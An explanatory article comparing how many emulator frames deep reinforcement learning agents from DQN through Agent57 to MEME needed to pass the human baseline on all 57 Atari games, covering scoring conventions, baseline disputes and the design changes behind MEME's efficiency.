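# Frames needed to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, from DQN to Agent57 and MEME

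## What is counted: frames, the human baseline and "all 57 games"

The Atari 57 suite is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home video console, that researchers use to compare programs that learn to play. The games run inside the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 testbed built around an emulator, which is software that imitates the console. They range from Pong, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, to Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore a labyrinth. The suite grew out of the company DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN (deep Q-network), a program that played many Atari games about as well as a human tester. Researchers still use the suite. In *Turning Sand to Gold*, Fiskus and Shaham (2025) used all 57 games to test a way for programs to learn more from the same experience.

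Results on the suite usually include a score relative to that tester's and the number of frames played. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 outscored the tester on every game, needing 78 billion frames for the slowest one. In 2022 a later DeepMind agent, MEME, did the same in 390 million frames. Both the score and the frame count depend on conventions, some of which are odd.

### Learning to play from pixels

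All these agents use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The agent is not given the rules. It receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action, and gets any change in the game score as its reward. DQN used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, so frame counts on the suite are per game.

DQN learns a number for each available action, called a Q-value. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, define it as the expected sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s:

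Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. They set it to 0.99, as DQN's designers had, so a reward 100 decisions away is weighted at about 37%. An agent with the true Q-values could pick the action with the highest Q-value every time. DQN has to estimate them with a neural network, and training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

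DQN also keeps a replay buffer, a store of its last million experiences, and trains on random samples from it. In van Hasselt and colleagues' setup, the network trains on 32 stored experiences after every four decisions, so each experience is used about eight times on average. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN's performance got much worse without replay.

### Frames and agent steps

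A frame is one image produced by the emulator, which runs at 60 frames per second of game time. A day of uninterrupted play is therefore 5.184 million frames. Agents normally hold each chosen action for four frames. Each choice counts as one agent step, so 1 billion frames are 250 million steps.

The literature mixes agent steps and emulator frames, starting with the original description of DQN, which gives the training as 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience. These figures agree only if the 50 million are agent steps, because 50 million emulator frames last less than ten days, while 200 million last 38.6. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who copied the setup, confirm this, writing "50M steps (i.e., 200M frames)".

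### How 49 games became 57

DQN's designers tested it on 49 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues added eight more later in 2015, and *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) then reported results on all 57. That has remained the usual number, although the testbed has more games. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde trained agents on 61 in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019).

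The eight games added to DQN's original 49 matter more than their number suggests, because they include Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists all three among ten especially challenging games. Skiing was the last game on which the agent passed the human score, so Agent57's figure of 78 billion frames would have been lower on the original 49 games.

### The human tester

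The human baseline also goes back to DQN. A professional games tester played on the same emulator at the same 60 frames per second, with the sound off and without pausing, saving or reloading. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the human score is the average over those episodes. Zero on the scale is the score of a program that chooses a random action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button.

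Two hours of practice are 432,000 frames, which allows a direct comparison with the agents:

| | Frames per game | Agent steps | Playing time | Multiple of the tester's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester, practice | 432,000 | – | 2 hours | 1 |
| DQN, whole training | 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days | about 460 |
| MEME, until it passed the baseline on all 57 | 390 million | 97.5 million | about 75 days | about 900 |
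| Agent57, until it passed the baseline on all 57 | 78 billion | 19.5 billion | about 41 years | about 180,000 |

Training can take much less time than the playing time it covers. Agent57 gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, and van Hasselt and colleagues needed only about a week on one graphics processor for 200 million frames. The last column also overstates the human's advantage, because a professional tester already knows what a ladder or a key is for, while the agent's network starts with no such knowledge.

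Human scores come in more than one table, partly because test games can start in more than one way. The emulator is deterministic, so an agent that always began from the same position could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. One remedy is the no-op start, in which the agent does nothing for up to 30 steps before it begins to play. The other is the human start, in which evaluators take 100 positions from a human expert's game, let the agent continue from each, and count only the points it earns from there. In Breakout, for example, the human tester's score is 31.8 in DQN's no-op table and 27.9 in the human-starts table that *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reprints.

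The no-op scores come in two versions. Wang and colleagues published a second table covering all 57 games, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reuses for episodes of 30 minutes instead of five. Some human scores changed considerably, falling from 15,693 to 6,952 in Ms. Pac-Man and rising from 13,157 to 47,389 in Asteroids. In Boxing, the human score rose from 4.3 to 12.1, which cut DQN's result from 1,708% of the human level to about 730%, even though DQN's raw score is higher in the newer table. The human and random scores that Badia and colleagues quote for Skiing match the newer table. Percentages of the human level reported in 2015 and 2020 may therefore have different denominators.

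### From raw scores to "all 57"

Raw scores are useless for comparing games, since a good result is 20 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Road Runner. Researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

For DQN on Breakout, with the original human figures, this is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. On Montezuma's Revenge, DQN and the random program both scored 0 and the tester scored 4,366.7, so the result is 0%.

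Such a failure barely changes an average over the suite. DQN's mean over its 49 games was 241%, and Breakout and Boxing alone supplied about 62 of those percentage points. The median, 93.5%, is less affected by outliers, but it depends only on the game in the middle of the ranking, so an agent could score zero on every game in the bottom third without changing it.

By 2020 the problem had become acute. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, had a mean of 5,662% and a median of 2,382%, both higher than Agent57's. It reached 27,469% on Beam Rider. On Venture it did no better than random play, and it passed the human baseline on only 51 games. Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped score, which cuts each game's result off at 0% and 100% before averaging:

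capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 100%), 0%)

The capped mean is 89.9% for MuZero and 100% for Agent57. It can reach 100% only if no game falls below the human baseline, which is the same condition as "all 57". Meeting that condition depends on the agent's worst game, so a high score on Beam Rider cannot compensate for a score below the baseline on Venture.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

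Reports on the suite use frame counts in three ways. The training budget is the total number of frames an agent trained on, whether or not it beat the human score. Frames to baseline is the number of frames after which an agent's score first passes the human score on a game. For the whole suite, it is the number for the slowest game. The score at a fixed budget compares how well agents play after the same number of frames.

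DQN had a training budget of 200 million frames, but it never beat the human baseline on all 57 games, so it has no frames-to-baseline figure. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists Agent57's budget as 100 billion frames, against the 78 billion it needed to beat the baseline on every game. MEME's listed budget is 1 billion frames, and *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) puts its frames to baseline at 390 million. The 200-fold saving in that title compares the two agents' frames to baseline, while their budgets differ by a factor of 100.

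The number of frames needed to beat the baseline on all 57 games also depends on a single game, the slowest one. Agent57 passed the human tester on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but took another 73 billion to pass on the remaining six. Comparisons at a fixed frame budget can instead show large gains in typical play. Wang and colleagues, following van Hasselt and colleagues' training setup, raised the median over 57 games from DQN's 79% to 152%, although their agent still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

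### The objection from world records

Toromanoff and colleagues think the tester's scores are far too low to support claims of superhuman play. They call the baseline a beginner's and compare it with world records registered on the website Twin Galaxies, which were available for 58 of their 61 games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a strong DQN successor of the time, had a median of roughly 200% on that scale, but 4.2% when the world record is set as 100%.

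Time limits explain little of this gap in a typical game. Record holders played for hours, while evaluators usually stop an agent after five or 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit in their own runs of Rainbow, the median rose only from 2.6% of the record at 30 minutes to 2.8%. The limit matters more in a game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies and its score grows with the time allowed.

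Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do. They argue that it still marks "reasonable performance" across the 57 games, and that agents which fall short of it often fail to learn the game at all. This is a fair reason to use the baseline for the "all 57" test, which is meant to catch those failures, but it does not justify calling an agent that passes the test "superhuman".

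The strength of the human baseline also varies widely from game to game. In Asteroids, the tester covered less than half a percent of the distance from random play to the world record, so Agent57's 322% of the human score is only 1.4% of the record. In Skiing, the game that determined Agent57's figure of 78 billion frames, the tester covered 92% of the distance from random play (−17,098.1) to the best possible score (−3,272), with a score of −4,336.9.

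Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, compiled the world records for all 57 games and proposes using them in the formula in place of the tester's scores. Fan also wants learning efficiency to count, with a limit of 200 million frames, and points out that 100 billion frames are 52.7 years of play, longer than Atari games had existed. Even with world records as the reference, outliers can still distort the mean. Agent57 averages 126% of the world records in Fan's figures, but that average no longer suggests mastery once the score for each game is capped.

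*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) gives the most recent summary with such a cap, set at 200% of the world record per game. With the cap, Agent57's mean falls to 76.3% and its median is 43.6%. LBC, the agent from *Learnable Behavior Control*, leads with a mean of 76.7% and a median of 64.9% after 1 billion frames of training. Even LBC's results vary widely from game to game. It beats the world record in Alien, with 279,704 points against 251,916, but scores 1,410 in Bank Heist, where the record is 82,058 and MEME reaches 87,793.

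## From 200 million to 78 billion frames: DQN to Agent57, 2015 to 2020

DQN's budget of 200 million frames per game was still standard in 2017. By early 2020, DeepMind had trained Agent57 on about 90 billion frames per game. Median scores rose steeply in those years, but the number of games above the human baseline stayed at 51 or 52 until Agent57 beat the baseline on all 57.

| Agent | Date | Training budget (frames per game) | Median human-normalised score | Games above the human baseline |
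|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 79% | – |
| Rainbow | 2017 | 200 million | 223% | – |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 434% | – |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 1,936% | 52 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 2,382% | 51 |
| Never Give Up | 2020 | – | 1,360% | 51 |
| Agent57 | March 2020 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 57 |

The figures for DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X come from *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), in which Horgan, Quan and colleagues introduced Ape-X. They compare agents by median score and do not count the games on which each agent beats the human baseline. The count of 52 games for R2D2 comes from Kapturowski's *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced R2D2 and calls it the first agent to exceed human level on that many. The other medians and counts come from Badia and colleagues,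 who give no frame budget for Never Give Up. The budgets for MuZero and Agent57 come from *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, although *Learnable Behavior Control* gives 100 billion frames for Agent57.

R2D2's budget is less certain. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) lists 37.5 billion frames over five days of training, or about 87,000 frames per second. Agent57's set-up, which is derived from R2D2's, produces about 67,000 steps per second. If those steps are emulator frames, five days of training at that rate would produce about 29 billion frames.

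### Parallel actors

Rainbow combined several published improvements to DQN and, like DQN, trained on 200 million frames. Ape-X used 22.8 billion. DQN took 9.5 days to process its frames on one graphics processor, and at that speed Ape-X's total would take about three years. Ape-X took five days because Horgan and colleagues separated playing from learning.

In Ape-X, 360 actors play at the same time, each on its own processor core with its own copy of the game. Each actor generates about 139 frames per second, a little over twice the speed of a real console. Together they generate 50,000 per second, which adds up to about 12 years of play in five days. The actors send their experience to a shared replay buffer. A single learner, running on a graphics processor, samples from the buffer and updates the neural network, and each actor fetches the latest version about every 2.8 seconds.

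Ape-X's learner processes about 9,700 experiences per second while the actors add 12,500, so the average experience is used less than once, compared with about eight times in DQN. This makes the choice of experiences important. Ape-X uses prioritised replay, in which the learner more often picks experiences where the network's prediction was badly wrong. The earlier version of that method gave new experiences the highest priority until the learner had processed them. With hundreds of actors, the learner would have spent its time on the newest experiences, so Ape-X's actors calculate the initial priorities themselves.

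The actors also differ in how often they act at random, from 40% of the time to less than 0.1%, which makes the shared experience more varied. Horgan and colleagues trained on six games for 35 hours with between 8 and 256 actors. Scores rose consistently with the number of actors, even though the learner made the same number of updates. With frames now so easy to generate, there was little reason to limit how many were used.

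### The games that more frames did not solve

R2D2 kept the parallel actors and added a recurrent network as short-term memory, so its decisions could depend on things no longer on the screen. According to Dorner, the planning agent MuZero processed its 20 billion frames in 12 hours on tens of Google's TPU chips.

In Badia and colleagues' run, R2D2 fell below the human baseline in five games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. MuZero fell short in those five and in Venture. R2D2 reached 90% of the human level in Solaris but only 3% in Pitfall!, and it did worse than random play in Skiing.

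Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye are hard-exploration games, in which an agent may take hundreds of actions before its first reward. DQN and its immediate successors explored by occasionally taking a random action. This works when points are easy to find by chance, but with 18 joystick actions to choose from, a random player has about a one in 3.6 trillion chance of producing any particular sequence of ten. An agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from, so even a thousand times more frames may not help.

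Skiing and Solaris are difficult for another reason, the long delay between an action and its consequences. In Skiing, the player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The agent gets its reward, which depends on the total time, only at the bottom, so it has to learn that a poor result came from a gate it missed long before.

The discount factor makes this worse. At DQN's setting of 0.99, a reward one minute (900 decisions) ahead keeps about 0.01% of its weight, compared with 91% at 0.9999. But a discount factor that high makes the learning targets much noisier, and Badia and colleagues found that using it for every game made R2D2 very unstable.

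### Never Give Up and Go-Explore

Never Give Up is R2D2 with an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. According to Badia and colleagues, it was the first agent to score any points in Pitfall! without built-in knowledge of the game. In their results it beat the human baseline on 51 of the 57 games, including all three hard-exploration games where R2D2 had failed. It still failed in Skiing and Solaris, and it fell below the human baseline in some games that R2D2 had won easily, among them Ice Hockey, Robotank and Surround.

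Go-Explore, a separate approach to the hard games, keeps a record of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. To decide which situations count as the same, it shrinks the screen to a coarse image, a method that *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes as highly specific to Atari. Go-Explore scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge after 10 billion frames, about nine times the human score, and also passed the human baseline in Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing and Solaris. Because its representation is tailored to these games, its results are weaker evidence that a general method can learn them.

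### How Agent57 works

Agent57 starts from Never Give Up and keeps its intrinsic reward, which multiplies two measures of novelty:

r_int = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, r_episodic, measures novelty within the current episode. A network converts each screen into a short list of numbers, and the agent stores these lists in a memory that it empties when the episode ends. The bonus is large when the current list is far from its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, and it shrinks as similar lists accumulate. The network learns to make these lists by predicting which action the agent took between consecutive screens, so the lists tend to capture what the agent can influence and leave out the rest. Without this training, a moving background would look new at every step, and the agent could collect bonuses by standing still.

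The factor α measures novelty over the whole of training. One network learns to predict the output that another network, with fixed random weights, produces for each screen. The prediction error is large on screens the agent has rarely seen and falls as they become familiar; α compares the current error with its running average. Under the formula's limits, long-term novelty can raise the episodic bonus up to fivefold but can never reduce it.

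The agent then needs to decide how much this bonus should count. Agent57 learns 32 policies (ways of playing) at once, numbered j = 0 to 31, each with its own total reward:

r_j = r_ext + β_j · r_int

Here r_ext is the reward from the game and β_j is the weight on novelty. Policy 0 has a weight of zero, so it optimizes only the game reward, while policy 31 has the highest weight, 0.3. Each policy also has its own discount factor, and a higher factor gives more weight to distant rewards. The policies focused on scoring have the highest factors, up to 0.9999, and the most exploratory policy has a factor of 0.99. Exploratory policies have less need to weigh distant rewards because novelty bonuses arrive at almost every step.

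Never Give Up also learned 32 policies, but with a single network for both kinds of reward. Badia and colleagues split the estimate in two:

Q_j = Q_ext + β_j · Q_int

One network learns the value of future game rewards and the other learns the value of future bonuses. The agent chooses actions using the sum of the two values. Badia and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting without neural networks, this gives the same result as learning the combined value directly. In practice, separate networks help because game scores and novelty bonuses can differ greatly in size and noisiness, and each network can adapt to its own type of reward.

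The problem appeared in a small test world, an empty room of 15 by 15 squares with one coin. Picking up the coin earns one point and ends the episode. A scoring policy should go straight to the coin, whereas an exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. With a single network, the scoring policy got worse as the weight on novelty increased. With two networks, it performed well across a wide range of weights.

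Never Give Up gathered the same amount of experience with each policy, whether or not the policy was useful in a given game. Agent57 instead treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying them all against playing the best one. At the start of each episode, an actor picks one of the 32 policies and keeps it for the whole episode. The reward for that choice is the game score, with no novelty bonus or discounting. Half the time the actor picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest average score over its last 160 episodes, after adding a small allowance for policies it has seldom tried. It ignores older episodes because the best choice changes as the agent improves.

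In Skiing, the bandit settled early on a policy with a high discount factor. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it at first mostly chose exploratory policies with low discount factors, then shifted to policies aimed at scoring points. In James Bond, R2D2 without a bandit learned to finish the game with about 30,000 points, but with one it learned to delay finishing and scored about 140,000.

The last change is simpler. Agent57 trains its recurrent network on stretches of 160 consecutive steps instead of 80, or about eleven seconds of play instead of five.

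### What each change contributed

Badia and colleagues tested these changes on ten games they call the challenging set: Beam Rider, Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Pong, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Venture. The table shows average scores for the six games that best separate the variants. "NGU" is the Never Give Up agent, and the next two columns each show that agent with one change added.

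| Game | Human | NGU | NGU + separate networks | NGU + bandit | Agent57, 80-step window | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 19,094 | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 15,334 | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100,314 | 63,953 | 43,823 | 80,582 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −24,271 | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,203 |
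| Solaris | 12,327 | 7,254 | 44,771 | 43,964 | 17,254 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −9.3 | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.6 | 9.5 |

Agent57 depends on the separate networks in Surround. The game resembles the room with the coin, because trapping the opponent scores a point but sends the player back to the start, while wandering on keeps producing new positions. Removing the separate networks reduces Agent57's performance on the ten games by more than 20%.

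Beating the human baseline on Skiing depends on the bandit over discount factors. The clearest evidence is a version of R2D2 with this bandit but no intrinsic reward, which beat the baseline on 54 games, all but Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. So delayed-reward games like Skiing did not need a novelty bonus, though these three hard-exploration games apparently did. This version also had a higher median score than Agent57, 2,358% against 1,933%, which suggests that the changes needed to beat the baseline on the last three games reduced Agent57's typical performance.

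A fixed high discount factor is nearly enough on its own to reach the human baseline on Skiing. Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 surpasses the baseline with a discount factor of 0.9999, but their table lists its score as −4,596, which is 98% of the human level.

The case for the longer window is weaker. The longer window slowed learning at first but made it more stable later, and it raised Agent57's score in Solaris from 17,254 to 44,200. Badia and colleagues conclude that every change is necessary for a capped score of 100% on the ten-game set. Yet in their table, Agent57 with the 80-step window beats the human baseline in all ten games. Individual runs may have fallen below the baseline even where the average did not, and most of these comparisons use only three runs per game.

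### The long tail and the Skiing margin

After 1 billion frames, five times DQN's total, Agent57 was above the human baseline in fewer than 20 games and still losing at Pong, according to the scores in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. Six games, including the hard-exploration games, were still below the baseline at 5 billion frames. Skiing was the last to pass it, at 78 billion. Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor that Skiing requires, which makes the learning targets noisier, so the agent needs more data to average out the noise. With 256 actors each producing about 260 steps per second, 78 billion frames take roughly two weeks, again assuming that the steps are emulator frames.

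Even then, Agent57 only just passed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* gives its Skiing score after 90 billion frames as −4,289 ± 628, which on the human-normalised scale is

(−4,289 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 100.4%

In the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues report a slightly better score, −4,203 ± 608, or 101.1%. The difference may arise because they report the highest average across runs at any point in training.

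Either way, the margin over the human tester is far smaller than the variation between runs. Agent57's results are averages over six runs per game. If the ± figures are standard deviations across those runs, at least one run must have scored below the human baseline, because six scores all above it could not vary so widely around an average so close to it. The average first passed the baseline at 78 billion frames, but with such a small margin, slightly luckier or unluckier runs could have moved that point by billions of frames.

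## How MEME reached the baseline in 390 million frames

MEME, short for "MEME is an Efficient Memory-based Exploration agent", is a reworked Agent57. It keeps the parallel actors, the novelty bonus and the bandit that chooses among policies. Most of the changes affect how the learner uses the experience the actors collect.

Agent57 needed so many frames partly because information about rewards spread slowly. Each training target includes the network's own estimate of what comes later, so a mistake in the network can feed back into its targets and grow. To prevent this, Agent57 calculated the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it replaced only every 1,500 updates. According to Badia and colleagues, the learner made about five updates per second, so each copy stayed in use for about five minutes. In that time the 256 actors generated around 20 million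 frames, assuming again that their reported steps are emulator frames. After a first reward in Pitfall!, the estimated values of the situations just before it could rise straight away, but those of much earlier situations could rise only after the target network had been replaced once or several times.

Agent57 also learned little from each frame. Each recorded sequence trained only the policy that had played it, one of 32. On the same assumption about steps, the published speeds imply that the learner used each sequence only about 1.5 times on average.

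MEME's designers removed these limits. Doing so made training unstable, and several of MEME's components are there to make it stable again.

### Targets from the current network

MEME calculates its targets with the current network, so a newly found reward can affect them after a single update. The older copy remains only as a reference point. Let Q be the current network's estimate for some action under policy j, Q_old the older copy's estimate for the same action, and G the training target. MEME ignores a sample when both of these conditions hold:

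|Q − Q_old| > α · σ_j

sign(Q − Q_old) ≠ sign(Q − G)

Here α is a fixed number and σ_j is the typical size of policy j's prediction errors. The first condition holds when the current estimate is outside the trust region, a band around the older estimate. The second holds when moving the current estimate towards its target would take it even further from the older one.

Suppose the older copy puts an action's value at 10, the band runs from 8 to 12, and the current estimate is 13. MEME drops the sample if the target is 15, but uses it if the target is 11, because the update would then bring the estimate back towards the band. Estimates can still leave the band, since all situations share one network and an update for one can shift the estimate for another.

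Most implementations of PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, contain a similar rule with a band of constant width, whereas MEME's band widens and narrows with the errors of each policy. MEME's designers also tried a penalty that pulled the current network towards the older copy. It was unstable in long runs until they added error scaling, described below, and even then the agent usually learned more slowly than with the trust region.

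### Keeping more of each sequence

Information also travels faster if each target covers many steps. Agent57 and MEME both use multi-step targets, which MEME calculates as

G = V(x₀) + δ₀ + γλ₀δ₁ + γ²λ₀λ₁δ₂ + …

V(x) is the average Q-value in state x under the policy that the agent is learning. Each δ measures how much better a step turned out than the network had predicted:

δ_k = r_k + γV(x_{k+1}) − V(x_k)

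The factors λ₀, λ₁ and so on lie between 0 and 1. They are multiplied together, so a single zero removes every later step from the target.

Agent57's method, Retrace, weights each recorded action by how likely the current policy is to choose it. A weight of zero cuts off the rest of the sequence. This is useful when the recorded action differs from what the current policy would do, since the rest of the sequence then follows from a choice the policy would not make. But the current policy almost always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so almost any other action causes a cutoff, even when the two actions are practically equal in value.

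MEME's designers first tried Peng's Q(λ), an older method that never cuts a sequence. It improved learning in many games with frequent rewards but did worse as the recorded behaviour moved away from the current policy. This was a serious drawback because MEME reuses old experience more often and shares it between policies. Watkins' Q(λ), another older method, cuts the sequence at every action that is not the best one.

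MEME uses a compromise called Soft Watkins Q(λ). A recorded action aᵢ passes a comparison with an alternative a if

Q(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Q(xᵢ, a) − κ · |Q(xᵢ, a)|

The factor λᵢ is 0.95 times the probability that the recorded action's value is no more than a tolerance κ below the value of an action drawn from the current policy. The tolerance is 1% (κ = 0.01). If the policy always picks an action worth 100, a recorded action worth 99.5 keeps the sequence going, while one worth 98 ends it. Even if the sequence never ends early, the factor of 0.95 reduces the weight of a step 20 decisions ahead to about 36%, before discounting.

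The designers tested tolerances of 0, 1% and 10% and found that 1% generally worked best. They also measured each method's average λ on eight games, between 200 and 250 million frames. Retrace's was by far the lowest, and MEME's was considerably higher with the 1% tolerance than with none.

### Training every policy on all the data

MEME has 16 policies instead of 32, and every sequence trains all of them. The training loss, which measures the errors that learning should reduce, is

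L = η · L_played + (1 − η) · (average of L₀ to L₁₅)

L_played is the loss for the policy that played the sequence. With η = 0.5, that policy gets about 53% of the weight and each of the others about 3%. To limit the computation, MEME's network produces the Q-values for all 16 policies in one pass. Agent57's network took the policy's number as an input and produced values for that policy alone.

Training the policies together creates a problem of scale. Their discount factors range from 0.97 to 0.9997, so a steady reward of one point per decision is worth about 33 points to the most short-sighted policy and 3,333 to the most far-sighted. Agent57 already compressed large values, but they could still produce much larger errors and dominate the updates to a shared network. MEME therefore divides each policy's errors by their typical size:

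σ_j = max(running σ, batch σ, 0.01)

The running σ is the standard deviation of policy j's errors over recent training, and the batch σ is the same measure for the current batch. The minimum of 0.01 prevents MEME from magnifying tiny, meaningless errors. The learner also uses the scaled errors to choose which sequences to replay more often, so a policy with large values does not dominate replay either.

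The bandit is less important in MEME than in Agent57. Agent57 had a separate bandit for each actor, while MEME has a central one that learns from all the actors. Its settings made little difference. "Human-level Atari 200x faster" suggests this may be because every policy now learns from all the data, whichever policy the bandit picks.

### A deeper network and a steadier policy

MEME's image-processing network is deeper than Agent57's. Deep networks usually contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, but several common types made MEME worse. The designers instead adapted NFNet, an image-recognition design that controls the signals by scaling the network's weights. During training, MEME also skips some layers at random to make the network more robust. It skips the same layers throughout a sequence, because changing them at every step would add noise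 to the targets.

Where Agent57 had separate networks for game rewards and novelty bonuses, MEME shares the image-processing layers and the memory, and splits the two estimates only in the final layers. It also trains their sum directly:

MEME: ½(Q_ext + βQ_int − G)²

Agent57: ½(Q_ext − G_ext)² + ½(βQ_int − βG_int)²

If the estimate for game rewards is 2 points too high and the weighted estimate for bonuses is 2 points too low, MEME's loss is zero and Agent57's is 4. MEME can ignore such errors because the agent chooses actions by the total. The drawback is that the two estimates no longer measure game rewards and bonuses exactly.

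In a further test, MEME's designers also merged the final layers and got similar results on the eight games, including Surround, where Agent57 had depended on separate networks. MEME's other stabilising measures apparently made the separation unnecessary.

The last new component deals with policy churn, the rapid changes in which action ranks best. When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a tiny update can reverse their order. This makes the targets jump and can cause sequences to be cut unnecessarily. MEME trains an additional output to imitate the choices that the Q-values imply, a technique called policy distillation. This output changes gradually over many updates, so it averages out brief reversals. MEME skips training this output on any step where it has already moved too far from the older copy's version.

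MEME sharpens the distilled policy when calculating targets, using a temperature setting fixed at 0.25. This turns a 60–40 split between two actions into about 84–16. Every temperature the designers tried between 0 and 1 worked better than having no distilled policy. Lower values tended to speed up learning, and higher ones made it more stable. When playing, the agent almost always takes the distilled policy's most likely action, because choosing at random according to its probabilities worked less well in some games with rare rewards.

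### Using each sequence six times

MEME has a replay ratio of 6, meaning the learner uses each stored sequence six times on average. Successive sequences overlap by half, so it uses each decision about 12 times, 50% more than in DQN.

MEME's designers tested ratios of 0.8, 3, 6 and 10, and chose 6. Raising the ratio from 3 to 6 helped more than raising it from 6 to 10, although 10 still brought moderate gains in H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. A ratio of 10 saves some frames but makes training take longer, because it requires two-thirds more learning per frame than a ratio of 6. The choice of 6 shows that the designers considered more than the number of frames.

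### Which changes mattered most

To find out what each change contributed, the designers removed the changes one at a time and trained the reduced agents on eight games: Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Tennis. These games have rare rewards, long delays and very different score ranges between them. For each version, the designers averaged three independent training runs and measured the area under the score curve up to 1 billion frames. This area is smaller if an agent learns more slowly or finishes with a lower score.

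Removing the trust region and going back to targets from the older copy reduced performance the most. The trust region also helped when the agent used those older targets, so its value does not depend entirely on the switch to the current network. Scaling the errors had the smallest effect, possibly because the trust region and other measures already provided some of the same stability.

The remaining changes helped to different degrees. Soft Watkins Q(λ) was most useful in games with rare or delayed rewards. Training all policies together and using the combined loss sped up learning in most games. Policy distillation sped up learning in some games and made the agent less likely to settle for a mediocre strategy in others.

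*Human-level Atari 200x faster* also reports a version of the test with R2D2, the agent that Agent57 is built on. The trust region and current-network targets were again the most important change, and R2D2 reached the human baseline in the most games when it had all the changes it could use. The improvements therefore do not depend on Agent57's novelty bonus or its family of policies. But removing one component at a time from a finished agent cannot show how many frames each one saved, especially when some components are there to make others work.

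### Scores at 200 million and 1 billion frames

For the main results, MEME's designers trained the agent with six random seeds on each of the 57 games for 1 billion frames. They compared its scores at 200 million frames, the number used to train DQN, with those of MuZero and Muesli, a DeepMind agent from 2021. The table also includes Agent57's scores after full training.

| | MEME | Muesli | MuZero | MEME | Agent57 |
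|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million | 1 billion | 90 billion |
| Games above the human baseline | 54 | 52 | 49 | 57 | 57 |
| Mean capped score | 98% | 92% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean human-normalised score | 3,305% | 2,523% | 2,856% | 4,087% | 4,766% |
| Median | 848% | 1,077% | 1,006% | 1,185% | 1,933% |
| 25th percentile | 282% | 269% | 153% | 478% | 387% |
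| 5th percentile | 100% | 15% | 28% | 119% | 116% |

At 200 million frames, MEME had the lowest median of the three agents but beat the human baseline in the most games, 54. The 5th percentile shows that its advantage was in the games where the others did worst. The count is slightly uncertain. When the designers repeatedly picked three of the six seeds at random, it was between 53 and 55 in 95% of cases.

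The three games on which MEME scored below the human baseline listed by Badia and colleagues are the same hard-exploration games on which R2D2 with a bandit had also scored below it.

| Game | Human score | MEME at 200 million frames | MEME at 1 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,863 (60%) | 12,437 (262%) |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 574 (12%) | 46,735 (702%) |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 64,145 (92%) | 100,799 (145%) |

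At 200 million frames, Private Eye was close to the human baseline, and its results varied enough between runs that some had probably passed it. Pitfall! had barely begun to improve by then and was the last game to pass, at 390 million frames. Skiing, the game that took Agent57 the longest, was already at 107% of the human level by 200 million. By 1 billion, MEME's average score there was −3,273, one point short of the best possible.

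Pitfall! also influenced the design. Muesli learns from a mixture of new and stored experience. Trying the same mixture in MEME made training more stable but lowered scores in the harder exploration games. The designers found no easy fix and dropped the idea.

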